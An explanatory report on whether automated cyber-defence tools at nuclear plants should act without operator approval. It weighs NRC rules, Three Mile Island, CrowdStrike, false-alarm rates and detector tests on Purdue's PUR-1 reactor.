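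### Why reserve decisions for people at all?

Some actions are reserved for people partly for legal reasons. According to the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, nobody may assign or transfer an operator's licence, which covers only one facility and the controls it specifies. The company cannot transfer the plant's licence without the NRC's written consent. Software can't hold either licence, and a regulator can't question or penalise it.

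But the protection system has no licence either, and the licensee is still responsible for what the system does. The law requires somebody to be responsible for a security tool's behaviour, but that alone does not require a person to approve each action. A company can take responsibility by reviewing the tool, approving it and accepting the consequences.

People are also needed for situations that nobody planned for. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, after the tsunami knocked out the power, staff used car batteries to get some instruments working again, a step no designer would have automated. Such improvisation takes time and some trustworthy information, and a cyberattack may leave people little time or, as at Natanz, give them false readings. Human judgement is therefore most valuable when events are slow and operators have at least one set of readings that the attacker could not have altered.

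Another reason is that trip logic is much easier to check than software that judges whether something looks hostile. In the earlier example of four channels, any two of which can trip the reactor, each channel either votes for a trip or does not, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations. The reactor should trip in 11 of them, and engineers can test all 16. A security tool that looked at 100 yes-or-no features of network traffic would have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible combinations. Its developers could test only a tiny sample, and an attacker would look for the cases they missed.

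The contrast is less sharp in practice. Digital protection systems also contain software that nobody can test completely, which is why the NRC is concerned about common-cause failure. Since 2022, NRC policy has allowed a wider range of arguments, including risk-based ones, for showing that a design handles such failures adequately. Some security tools also apply rules, such as disconnecting any device not on an approved list, that are as simple as the one for a reactor trip. The need to check tools is a reason to prefer predictable ones, but it is not an argument against automation itself.

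The last reason for reserving some actions for people is that changes to the plant must be controlled. A safety analysis describes a plant in a particular configuration, and the licensee must manage any departure from it. For some safety-significant equipment, Part 53, a newer set of US licensing rules, requires the licensee to identify who has authority to change the configuration and to ensure that every affected organisation at the plant is notified and approves, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. An automated tool that disconnects a device changes the configuration, even if only for an hour, without notifying those organisations or getting their approval.

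This is a practical concern because at both Davis-Besse and Hatch, the trouble came through connections that some staff didn't know about or understand. But the departments could agree beforehand on which devices the tool may disconnect and when. They could not meaningfully approve a tool that keeps changing its own rules after the review, for instance by learning from new traffic.

### Three Mile Island

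The best-known example used to argue against human authority is the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and the reactor tripped automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling circuit, then stuck open and let water escape. About two minutes after the pumps stopped, the falling pressure automatically triggered emergency injection of cooling water.

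The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the circuit, so the operators concluded that the circuit was getting too full and sharply cut the injection within a few minutes. The circuit was actually losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in it was keeping the tank's level up. The control panel light that suggested the relief valve had closed showed only that the signal to close had been sent. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

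Operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, when they cut off injection while a relief valve was stuck open. That reactor was at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

Defenders of human authority can reply that the instruments were misleading and that the operators had been trained to fear overfilling the circuit. They can also point out that, more than two hours into the accident, a recently arrived supervisor stopped the leak by having another valve in the same line closed.

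The NRC's response partly supports this reply. *Task I.C* aimed to make procedures "technically correct, explicit, and easily understood". In the weeks after the accident, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to leave injection running until certain measurements showed that the water was safely below its boiling point. The NRC also turned to automation, and its *References and Guidance* for digital instrumentation lists a requirement for an automatic reactor trip, in anticipation of trouble, when the turbine trips or the main water supply to the steam generators fails. But operators could still stop the injection.

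All this shows that better information and clear rules for stopping can make the error less likely, but not that operators would do well in a cyberattack, when someone may be falsifying the information on purpose. An attacker who could make a gauge read like the one at Three Mile Island might trick the operators into switching off the cooling themselves.

The Three Mile Island accident is also weak evidence for automated cyber response. The injection started because of a measured pressure, and the operators overrode it because of an interpretation that seemed reasonable but was wrong. Security software that blocks a device because its traffic looks hostile is also acting on an interpretation, and a person who approves its advice without checking adds little protection. The accident is a reason to be wary of letting any interpretation, whether from a person or from software, override physical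 protection.

### Looser operator rules for some new reactors

The NRC has already relaxed its operator requirements for some future plants. It published Part 53 as a final rule on 30 March 2026, as an alternative to the older licensing rules. Part 53 requires individually licensed operators at plants that rely on people to limit the effects of an accident. A plant whose design can limit those effects without people is a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility and may use generally licensed reactor operators, whom the NRC does not license individually.

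The table compares the older provisions with those in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*.

| Matter | Existing plants (Part 50) | Plants under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may operate the controls | Individually licensed operators | The same, or generally licensed operators at self-reliant plants |
| Other equipment that may affect power | A licensed operator at the controls must know and consent | An operator must be monitoring plant conditions |
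| Number of operators | Fixed minimum for each shift | Set by the plant's approved staffing plan |
| Emergency departure from the licence | A senior operator must approve first | A senior operator or, at self-reliant plants, a generally licensed operator must approve first |

For security software, the most important change is from operator consent to operator monitoring. At a Part 53 plant, a tool could in principle disconnect equipment that affects power without the consent of the operator monitoring the plant.

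Part 53 goes further for load following, in which a plant adjusts its output to match grid demand. An operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with tighter limits than usual must be able to refuse a demand immediately if it would threaten safety. The monitoring requirement does not apply during load following. This exception suggests that automated changes in power would otherwise come under the requirement, which modestly supports reading the older paragraph (j) broadly as well.

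These relaxations hardly apply to a security tool at an existing plant. The NRC allows generally licensed operators where the reactor's design makes human action less important in an accident, and installing new software does not change an old reactor's design. Even at a self-reliant plant, a person must approve an emergency departure from the licence before it happens.

### What the 2026 licensing proposal would change

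On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). Its summary of the major provisions lists no change to who may operate the controls, how many operators a plant needs or who approves emergency departures. None of the 17 key provisions covered in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns these matters either. The full package is more than 550 pages, so it could still contain a smaller amendment that the summaries leave out.

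The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would somewhat weaken Criterion 20 by letting applicants deviate from any of the General Design Criteria without asking for an exemption. They would instead justify the deviation in the licence application, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, and operating reactors would keep their existing licensing terms. A company could then argue that some protective action in a new design need not start automatically. Few companies are likely to want this for urgent actions, since many new designs aim to depend less on operators.

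The proposal would make less difference to IEEE 603. It would let companies propose alternatives to more technical standards, but they can already do so for the rules on protection and safety systems. Public comments closed on 31 August 2026. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the agency aimed to have the commission review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

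## How could an automated cyber response interfere with plant safety?

Most responses to a suspected cyberattack cut off something the attacker is using, such as a network connection, a running program or an account. At a nuclear plant, the operators or the safety systems may be using the same thing. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, demonstrates the usual steps on industrial equipment, including isolating an operator's display panel, disabling accounts and restoring software from backups. A factory can often stop production during these steps, but a reactor needs cooling and working instruments even after it has shut down.

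The table lists seven common responses and the problems each could cause at the different layers of a plant. The entries are inferences from what the equipment does, and a particular plant's design may rule some out.

| Response | Office and business network (layer 4) | Control room (layer 3) | Automation and protection (layer 2) | Signals, sensors and actuators (layers 1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
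| Block traffic | A website or shared folder stops working | A display goes blank or freezes | A controller works from an old reading | A reading or a valve command does not arrive |
| Isolate a device | One employee loses a computer | Operators lose a workstation | Protection loses a channel, or a controller loses its inputs | Every signal passing through the device disappears |
| Stop a process | A program closes and unsaved work is lost | The alarm list stops updating | Control logic stops and equipment moves to its failure state | A digital instrument stops reporting |
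| Revoke an account | One employee cannot log in | An operator is locked out | Devices that log in to each other stop exchanging data | A technician cannot adjust an instrument |
| Restore earlier software | Recent work is lost | Displays show old alarm limits | A controller runs on old settings | An instrument uses an old calibration |
| Install a patch | The computer restarts | Displays are unavailable or slow | A controller restarts or behaves differently | An instrument's output changes slightly |
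| Switch to a backup | Users may notice nothing | Displays show older or incomplete data | The standby takes over and has no standby of its own | Readings come from a different sensor |

### Blocking traffic and isolating devices

An organisation needs to know which network traffic a plant depends on before it can safely let a tool block any. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment, acknowledges that this may be hard to determine and suggests temporarily allowing and recording all communication. But a month of recordings at steady full power would not include messages that devices exchange only during a reactor trip or refuelling. A tool that relied on those recordings might block unfamiliar traffic just after a trip, when operators most need their readings.

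A block that freezes a display on its last reading is more dangerous than one that blanks it, because operators will notice a blank display but may keep trusting a frozen one. A controller that loses its readings may hold its last output or move its equipment to a preset failure state. Designers have to choose that state for each device, and NIST gives the example of valves that fail closed and interfere with cooling.

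Blocking traffic can also help. At Browns Ferry, cutting off the excess traffic early enough might have kept the pumps running, since the owner later ran them with their controllers disconnected from the network.

Isolating part of a protection system reduces its redundancy. In the earlier example of four channels, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the trip fails about four times in a million. If a tool isolates one channel and the protection system treats it as not voting, two of the remaining three must work. The chance of failure then rises to about 300 in a million, roughly 75 times higher. Some systems would instead count the missing channel as a vote to trip. This makes the trip more likely to work when needed, but a false reading from any one of the other three channels would also shut the reactor down.

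The tool could also isolate all four channels at once. If it mistakes part of one channel's software for malware, it will probably do the same in every channel that runs that software. The reactor would then either trip immediately or lose that automatic protection, depending on how the system treats missing channels. Redundancy gives little defence against this because the tool is a common cause of failure.

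### Stopping programs and locking accounts

Closing a suspicious program rarely does lasting damage on an office computer, but on a plant controller it might stop the program that holds a steam generator's water level steady. NIST recommends setting up anti-malware tools on industrial equipment to limit their effect on it, for example by notifying staff rather than quarantining files. Even a scan that finds nothing can be a problem, because it uses processor time the controller may need to respond promptly.

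An automated response that revokes one account could lock out several people, because staff on industrial systems often share accounts and control-room operators often stay logged in continuously. NIST warns that even ordinary passwords on control consoles could create a safety problem if they lock out or delay operators during critical events. For systems that run continuously, it suggests sounding an alarm after repeated failed logins instead of locking the account. Locked-out operators could normally still shut down the reactor with a hardwired trip button, which needs no login, but they might have more trouble managing the cooling afterwards if they usually do it through the screens.

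Programs use accounts too, so revoking many accounts at once can stop services that nobody suspected of being compromised. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts rules for self-driving cars to automated cyber defence and tests them on two hypothetical failures. One is a mass lockout during maintenance, for which the paper proposes removing the defence tool's authority to revoke credentials across a whole organisation.

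### Restoring and patching software

Restoring a backup is a good way to remove malware if the backup is clean and still suits the equipment. Suppose engineers replaced a pump during the last refuelling and changed its alarm limits. Restoring a backup from before the refuelling would bring back the old limits, and the operators might not notice until an alarm came late. At Hatch, restarting one updated computer reset values on another. NIST cautions that restarting a control system in response to an anomaly may not always be feasible, and that staff should schedule restarts around operations.

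The argument for automatic patching is that people patch systems too slowly. According to figures in *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020), organisations took an average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system in 2018, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Ko favours software that finds and repairs its own flaws without disrupting normal work. But he also says that the software running a nuclear plant should not shut down abruptly, and many patches need a restart.

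A patch that removes a security flaw can also make the plant less safe. NIST notes that a patch may change how the operating system works with a control application, which can then lose some of its functions. It advises testing patches on offline systems, letting people who know the equipment decide when to install them, and installing them during planned outages. American reactors usually refuel every 18 or 24 months, so following this advice could leave a flaw unpatched for more than a year. During that time, the plant would have to limit access to the vulnerable equipment.

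### Switching to a backup

Switching to a backup is the least disruptive of the listed responses, provided the backup is working, up to date and independent of the attacked system. If both systems run the same software, the attacker may already have altered both. Even when the switch works, the plant may have no backup left if the second system fails.

Powell and colleagues' demonstration includes isolating a local store of plant data and checking a duplicate in the cloud. At a nuclear plant with a one-way gateway, a duplicate outside the protected network could serve business staff but not the control room, so operators would need another copy inside it.

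An automated cyber response could disrupt a plant's emergency communications without touching any reactor equipment. On 26 June 2026, with the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina at full power, staff learned that a nationwide outage of a notification service had disabled both the primary and the alternate methods of calling in emergency workers. The plant reported a major loss of off-site communications, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 29, 2026* (2026). A security tool that cut the plant off from the same service could have had the same effect. Blocking traffic on a business network is usually harmless to safety, but someone has to check whether emergency functions depend on that traffic.

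### A spurious trip is safe but has a cost

Several of these responses could end in a spurious trip, which is safe in the sense that it leaves the reactor in a state the plant is designed to handle. A tool whose worst possible mistake was an occasional trip, with everything else working, would be hard to call a serious danger to the public.

But after each trip, other equipment has to work. Unit 2 of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee tripped at 4:41 p.m. on 30 July 2024, and the emergency supply of water to its steam generators started. Nobody outside the plant was harmed, but the operator had to report the event, as the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 30, 2024* (2024) records. If such a water supply failed to start once in 10,000 attempts (an invented figure), one extra trip a year would add very little risk, but a tool that caused a trip every week would add about a 0.5 per cent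 chance each year of needing the next line of defence.

Trips also cost money and wear out equipment. A 1,000-megawatt plant that stays off for two days, as Hatch did, loses 48,000 megawatt-hours of output. At an illustrative $40 per megawatt-hour, that is about $1.9 million in lost sales, not counting inspections and restarting. Each rapid shutdown also suddenly changes the temperature of metal parts, and designers allow for only a limited number of these changes over a plant's life.

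A response is more worrying if it trips the reactor and also removes displays or locks accounts. The operators then have to manage decay heat with less information than usual. Reversing the response may take seconds, but the reactor will still be shut down.

### Why most alarms would be false

How often a tool would do these things by mistake depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. Suppose a monitoring tool examines 100,000 events a day, such as logins, connections and commands. It raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. The plant suffers one real attack in ten years.

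The tool produces one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. It also produces an average of 0.099 true alarms a year, which is one attack in ten years multiplied by the 99 per cent chance of detecting it. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

$$p = \frac{0.099}{0.099 + 365} \approx 0.00027$$

or about 0.027 per cent. Roughly one alarm in 3,700 is real, even though the tool is right about 99,999 harmless events in every 100,000.

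Better detection would hardly change this probability, which would still round to 0.027 per cent if the tool caught every attack. Reducing false alarms a hundredfold would help much more, raising it to about 2.6 per cent. The attack rate matters just as much, but nobody knows it because there is so little public data. One attack a year would raise the original figure to about 0.27 per cent.

NIST points out that behaviour that might indicate an intrusion elsewhere can be normal on industrial systems, and recommends learning what normal traffic looks like and tuning the tool to it. But maintenance, refuelling and reactor trips all produce unusual traffic, so real false alarms would probably cluster around them rather than arrive evenly at one a day. Immediately after a trip, an alarm may be less likely than usual to mean an attack, and a mistaken block may do more harm.

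### How strong must the evidence be?

A low probability does not by itself rule out acting. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are usually false, because leaving costs little and staying in a real fire could be fatal. The same comparison works for a cyber response. Let $B$ be the net loss that the response averts when the attack is real, after subtracting any disruption it causes. Let $C$ be the harm it does when there is no attack. On average, the response does more good than harm if

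$$pB - (1-p)C > 0$$

Rearranging gives the threshold for acting:

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Equivalently, $B/C$ must exceed $(1-p)/p$. In the example this ratio is 365 divided by 0.099, so $B$ must be more than about 3,700 times $C$.

*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) applies the same kind of trade-off to a simulated network of four computers. The defender loses 800 points if the attacker reaches a target, 30 for resetting one computer and 50 for resetting all of them. If an attack were certain to reach a target without a reset and certain to fail with one, resetting one computer would make sense when the probability of an attack was above 30/800, or 3.75 per cent, and resetting all of them when it was above 6.25 per cent. A single alarm from the nuclear example would not justify either reset. Booker and Musman chose the point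 values somewhat arbitrarily, and their full model also lets the defender wait for more evidence, which is more attractive when the attacker moves slowly.

More evidence can change the answer considerably. Suppose a second detector also catches 99 per cent of attacks and goes off in only one in 1,000 of the first detector's false alarms. Both would give a false alarm together 0.365 times a year and detect a real attack together about 0.098 times a year. When both go off, the probability of a real attack rises to 21 per cent, and $B$ has to be only 3.7 times $C$. If a third detector performed as well as the second and also went off, the probability would reach 99.6 per cent.

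These figures assume that the detectors make mistakes independently, which they may not. Suppose half of the first detector's false alarms come from maintenance work that also sets off the second. Both would then raise a false alarm together about 183 times a year, and the probability that a joint alarm meant a real attack would be 0.05 per cent. Two products that monitor the same network traffic could easily have this problem. A physical measurement, or a phone call to ask whether anyone is working on the device, would corroborate an alarm better.

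The next table applies the threshold to five responses. The dollar values are invented, and "two alarms" means alarms from the independent pair above.

| Response | Harm if there is no attack ($C$) | Net loss averted if there is ($B$) | Threshold | Enough evidence from one alarm (0.027%)? | From two alarms (21%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save extra network records and alert an analyst | 20 dollars | 1 million dollars | 0.002% | Yes | Yes |
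| Isolate an office laptop | 200 dollars | 1 million dollars | 0.02% | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Block a maintenance computer | 50,000 dollars | 10 million dollars | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| Isolate a controller that supplies water to the steam generators, at full power | 4 million dollars | 10 million dollars | 29% | No | No |
| Isolate a protection channel | 10 million dollars | 30 million dollars | 25% | No | No |

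Low-harm responses can save more than they cost even when nearly every alarm is false. In the laptop example, 365 mistaken isolations a year cost $73,000, while the occasional correct one saves an average of $99,000.

For a protection channel, $B$ and $C$ are unlikely to differ as much, because the plant loses the channel whether an attacker disables it or the tool isolates it. Isolation may still stop the attack from spreading or prevent false votes, but it is unlikely to do thousands of times more good than harm.

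The cost of a possible nuclear accident could make $B$ very large. If one in 1,000 real attacks would lead to a 200-billion-dollar accident that isolating the water controller would have prevented, $B$ would be 200 million dollars and the threshold about 2 per cent. One alarm would still fall far short, though two independent alarms would be enough. But a mistaken isolation could also contribute to an accident in rare cases, which would increase $C$. The result depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. Regulators also do not normally let a plant trade a required safety function for an expected saving, so passing the threshold is better understood as a minimum requirement for automation than as permission.

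Kang and colleagues' other invented case shows why even a reversible action can fail this test. A tool detects a server renaming many files, classifies the activity as ransomware, and isolates the server. The activity is an approved data transfer, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers are using. The tool's operators had logged everything and rehearsed how to undo the isolation, but had not given the tool the transfer schedule. At a plant, the equivalent would be a tool with no information about a repair.

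### When the attacker wants the response

Responding to a real attack can also cause harm, which the calculation so far has not included. An intruder who knows that a tool disconnects suspicious devices may try to make a healthy device look suspicious. The alarm would correctly indicate an attack, but the tool would disconnect the device the intruder wanted disconnected. An intruder might get a well-protected controller disconnected this way even without being able to alter it.

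The $p$ in the threshold should therefore be the probability that the response will help, which can be much lower than the probability of an attack. In the example above, three independent detectors gave a 99.6 per cent probability of a real attack. If attackers had deliberately provoked half of those alarms, the response would help only 49.8 per cent of the time, and $B$ would have to be at least as large as $C$ instead of only 0.4 per cent as large.

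More detectors may not stop an attacker from provoking a response, because the attacker may be able to set them all off. A reading from an instrument the attacker cannot reach would be more useful. It would also help to prevent the tool from acting on devices whose loss would benefit an attacker. If the tool can only save extra records, an attacker gains very little by provoking it.

People can fall for provocation too, but they can judge whether a threat is credible, as Korea Hydro did when it kept its reactors running. A tool with a fixed rule responds the same way each time, so an attacker who learns the rule can plan for the response and may be able to trigger it at many plants at once.

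### When the security tool is the fault

Security software often needs deep access to the computer it protects, so a defect in it can do as much damage as an attack. The clearest example is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. As Kang and colleagues also note, the software was not responding mistakenly to a suspected attack. The outage is therefore evidence about the risk of installing such a tool, whatever authority the tool has to act.

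The software ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sent it small files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one type of file, whose definition called for 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program did not read it. The new file required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

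CrowdStrike had tested this part of the software, but the tests also accepted any value for the 21st input. An automatic checker approved the new file because it was also built for 21 inputs. Several earlier files had worked properly, which made the company too confident in the process. CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages, so it could not catch the problem on a small group of computers first.

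CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Some recovered after several restarts, but others needed someone to work on them directly. *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a Microsoft repair tool that ran from a USB drive. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows machines online with the software was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

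The CrowdStrike outage affected more than offices. Delta Air Lines reportedly cancelled more than 5,500 flights (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*). The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* describes how some emergency call centres could still answer the phone but had lost their computer systems. That resembles a control room that has lost its displays but still has its hardwired controls. The energy equipment company GE Vernova used the software on monitoring devices at customers' sites. Its *CrowdStrike Configuration Update Issue Holding Statement* (2024) reported only slight disruption to most of its monitoring systems, but warned that some devices might need repair on site.

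At a nuclear plant, a similar defect could disable every workstation running the same security software, including the spares. A one-way gateway would have kept the July 2024 file from reaching a protected network over the internet. Staff would have had to carry the file in, and could have tested it on a spare machine first. Updating by hand means the tool gets information about new attacks later. That delay may be acceptable for equipment that changes rarely, and a tool that relies on a fixed list of approved devices needs fewer updates.

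Even without a bad update, the tool may stop working. If all traffic has to pass through it, the plant must decide whether a failed tool should let everything through or nothing. Letting everything through removes the security protection, and letting nothing through could cut the control room off from its instruments. A tool that only monitors a copy of the traffic avoids this choice because the plant's messages do not pass through it, but this also means it cannot block them.

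## How well have detection and response tools performed in reactor tests?

Detection software has done well on recorded reactor data when an attack resembled the ones it was trained on, but one tool lost all ability to tell attacks from faults when the attack was new. Most of the nuclear tools described below only detect or advise. Software that responds by itself has been tested mainly on imitation water plants and office networks. One of those tests counted how often the defence pushed the plant past a safety limit.

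In 2023 Ayodeji and colleagues judged most machine-learning tools of this kind "hypothetical and not yet scalable in real plants", because little validated nuclear data was public. Newer work uses data from a real but very small reactor.

### An adviser for reactor operators

Between 2016 and 2019, a team led by Ohio State University developed a tool to help operators respond to cyberattacks. The team worried that operators might mistake an attack for a broken component, follow the procedure for that fault, and make things worse. *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats* (Smidts, Ray and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that separates attacks from faults, a game-theory model used to recommend responses, and a display.

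The classifier compares what each component does with what it should do. Equipment outside the plant's network collects physical readings, control commands and features of network traffic. Mathematical models and duplicate controllers running the same software supply the expected outputs. If a valve receives the right command and doesn't move, for example, it has probably failed. If a controller sends a command that its duplicate doesn't, someone may have tampered with it. A Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities by their probabilities, then estimates whether each component is normal, failed or compromised. An attacker who altered the software before delivery might defeat this comparison, because the duplicate could have the same alteration.

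The team tested the classifier on a hardware version of the system that controls a steam generator's water supply, connected to a full-scope plant simulator. They designed 19 attacks and 7 faults (four valve failures and three pipe leaks). They used 9 of the attacks and 2 of the faults to tune the classifier's probabilities by hand. The classifier sorted the other 15 events correctly and located the source of 14.

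Classifying all 15 events correctly is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the events were a random sample, a classifier that was wrong 18 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting all 15 right. Only five of the events were faults, and a classifier that misclassified 45 per cent of faults would have about the same chance of getting all five right. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often the classifier would mistake a fault for an attack and set off a needless cyber response.

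To recommend responses, the team modelled the attacker and the operators as players in a game. At each step the attacker can try to compromise the sensors, the main control computer or its backup, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The operators can switch to the backup computer, take manual control, replace the sensor readings with an approximate model of the plant, or do nothing.

The team assumed that relying on a compromised component gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per step, at a cost of $100 million. The expected loss is therefore

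$$10^{-4} \times 10^{8} = 10{,}000 \text{ dollars per step}$$

The team assumed a 20 per cent chance that using either manual control or the approximate model would interrupt the main water supply, for an expected loss of $2,000 per step. Switching to either is much better than relying on compromised equipment, but worse than leaving healthy equipment alone.

The recommended strategy is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. When all the equipment is still healthy, the operators always act, switching to the approximate model 58 per cent of the time and to the backup computer 42 per cent of the time. Choosing at random makes the response harder for an attacker to plan around, but a random choice would be awkward to write into a plant procedure.

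The strategy never includes waiting because the game always has an attacker. At a real plant, where nearly all alarms may be false, operators who followed it would often give up good sensors for an approximation. The classifier would have to rule out false alarms before anyone used the strategy.

A second version of the game covers 24 hours in continuous time. Smidts and colleagues report that its strategy carried less risk than fixed rules similar to current practice, though they compared the two within their own model.

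The display shows each digital component as a block with bars for a cyberattack, a fault and an unknown cause. The bars become longer and more solid as the evidence gets stronger. The team left a study with operators for later, so the project doesn't show whether the advice would help a control-room crew or distract it.

### Tests on Purdue's reactor

PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, is allowed to produce at most 10 kilowatts of heat, 1/300,000 of the output of the 3,000 MW reactor in the earlier examples. Its decay heat just after shutdown is at most about 700 watts, less than a typical electric kettle uses. It was also the first US reactor licensed to operate with fully digital instrumentation and control, so researchers can collect realistic data at little risk.

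The NRC-sponsored *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) used PUR-1 to try to distinguish cyberattacks from malfunctions. In the test scenario, an operator presses the trip button and the reactor doesn't trip. An attacker may also falsify readings or flood the network with traffic. An anomaly classifier checks 67 reactor signals for abnormal behaviour, and a traffic classifier checks 11 network signals for flooding. If the reactor signals are abnormal, a cause classifier attributes this to false data or to another problem.

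The software was almost perfect on attacks like those in its training data. The anomaly classifier missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal 20-second windows of data and raised no false alarms in 37,560 normal ones. The other two classifiers made no mistakes.

The team then falsified different reactor signals during a flood of traffic. The traffic classifier still made no mistakes, but the anomaly classifier missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal windows, or 23 per cent. The cause classifier labelled all 5,981 windows without false data as attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, was 34 per cent, the same as it would have earned by labelling every window an attack.

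An automated cyber response would depend on whether the tool attributes a problem to an attack or to an ordinary fault. A tool that can detect abnormal reactor behaviour but classifies every unfamiliar problem as an attack would also respond to ordinary faults.

The way the team made the data also limits what a good score would mean. They edited recordings of normal operation rather than disabling the trip, changing the trip-button signal so that someone seemed to have pressed the button without effect. Nothing in those recordings shows why the trip failed. If an attacker disabled the trip without falsifying readings or flooding the network, the software would label this the same way as a malfunction.

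The traffic classifier has the opposite problem, because it treats any flood as an attack. It would probably have classified the Browns Ferry incident as an attack, although nobody found an attacker there. The floods in the test were also easy to detect, because they raised traffic from about 30 packets a second to 870 or 24,000.

The absence of false alarms in 37,560 windows is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 37,560, by the same reasoning as for the unused reporting rule. At the highest of those rates, software that checked a new window every second would raise about seven false alarms a day.

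### Finding replayed readings

A replay attack feeds old sensor readings to the operators, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) looked for such attacks in recordings from PUR-1. They used nine signals from 47 operating cycles of about 95 minutes each and from 24 recordings of reactor trips.

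The simulated attack starts just after a reactor trip. It replaces one to six signals with 20 seconds of earlier steady readings, repeated five times, so the reactor appears to stay at power for 100 seconds. A companion study, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), covers the more dangerous reverse, in which false data make the reactor appear shut down while it is still at high power.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The team trained it only on normal data, so it should reconstruct normal readings well and falsified ones badly. It checks the last ten seconds of readings and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The table shows how its accuracy changes with the threshold.

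| Error threshold | Normal data | One replayed signal | Six replayed signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.15, the detector raises false alarms about 3 per cent of the time on normal data, which would add up to about 43 minutes over a full day. Steady operation would probably produce fewer, because the reconstruction errors are largest during start-up and shutdown, but false alarms would do the most harm at those times.

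In the replay tests, each recording lasts about 800 seconds and the replay only 100. If the score counts every second equally, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 87.5 per cent accurate. The 88 per cent accuracy for one replayed signal at a threshold of 0.20 is therefore hardly better than having no detector, but the 96 per cent at 0.15 is a real success.

After an alarm, the software works out which signals are responsible. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The software replaces some of the signals with the behaviour expected after a trip and measures how the reconstruction error changes. It then imagines putting the observed signals back one at a time. A signal's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the error, averaged over every possible order:

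$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{R}\Big(E(B_R + k) - E(B_R)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of signal $k$, and $p$ is the number of signals. The signals can go back in $p!$ orders, and $R$ is one of those orders. $B_R$ is the group of signals that go back before $k$ in order $R$, and $B_R + k$ is that group with $k$ added. $E$ is the error when only the signals in a group keep their observed readings.

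Suppose there are two signals, A and B. The error is 0.05 when both follow their expected behaviour, 0.25 with only A's observed readings, 0.15 with only B's, and 0.45 with both. Restoring A's observed readings adds 0.20 to the error if A is restored first and 0.30 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B's value, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The two values add up to the whole increase of 0.40, and A looks more suspicious because its value is larger.

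In the PUR-1 tests, the values for replayed neutron readings rose for about 15 seconds, while the true readings would have been falling, and stayed high until the replay ended. The software identified at least 95 per cent of each replayed signal's length. It needed about ten seconds after the trip to find a pattern, and kept marking signals for about ten seconds after the replay stopped.

A sensor stuck at its last value would also show no drop after a trip. Vasili and colleagues argue that the repeating pattern distinguishes a replay, but they did not aim to separate replays from sensor faults in depth. Their attacks also left three signals describing control-rod movement untouched, so that the software could detect the contradiction with the replayed signals. An attacker who replayed those three as well might be harder to detect.

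### Simulators and digital twins

Researchers use simulators to study attacks on full-size plants. Patel, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit*, built software that inserts attacks into a live simulation, and focused on controlling a steam generator's water level. In preliminary tests, a Kalman filter, which predicts readings from a model of the physics and corrects the prediction as new measurements arrive, gave robust results.

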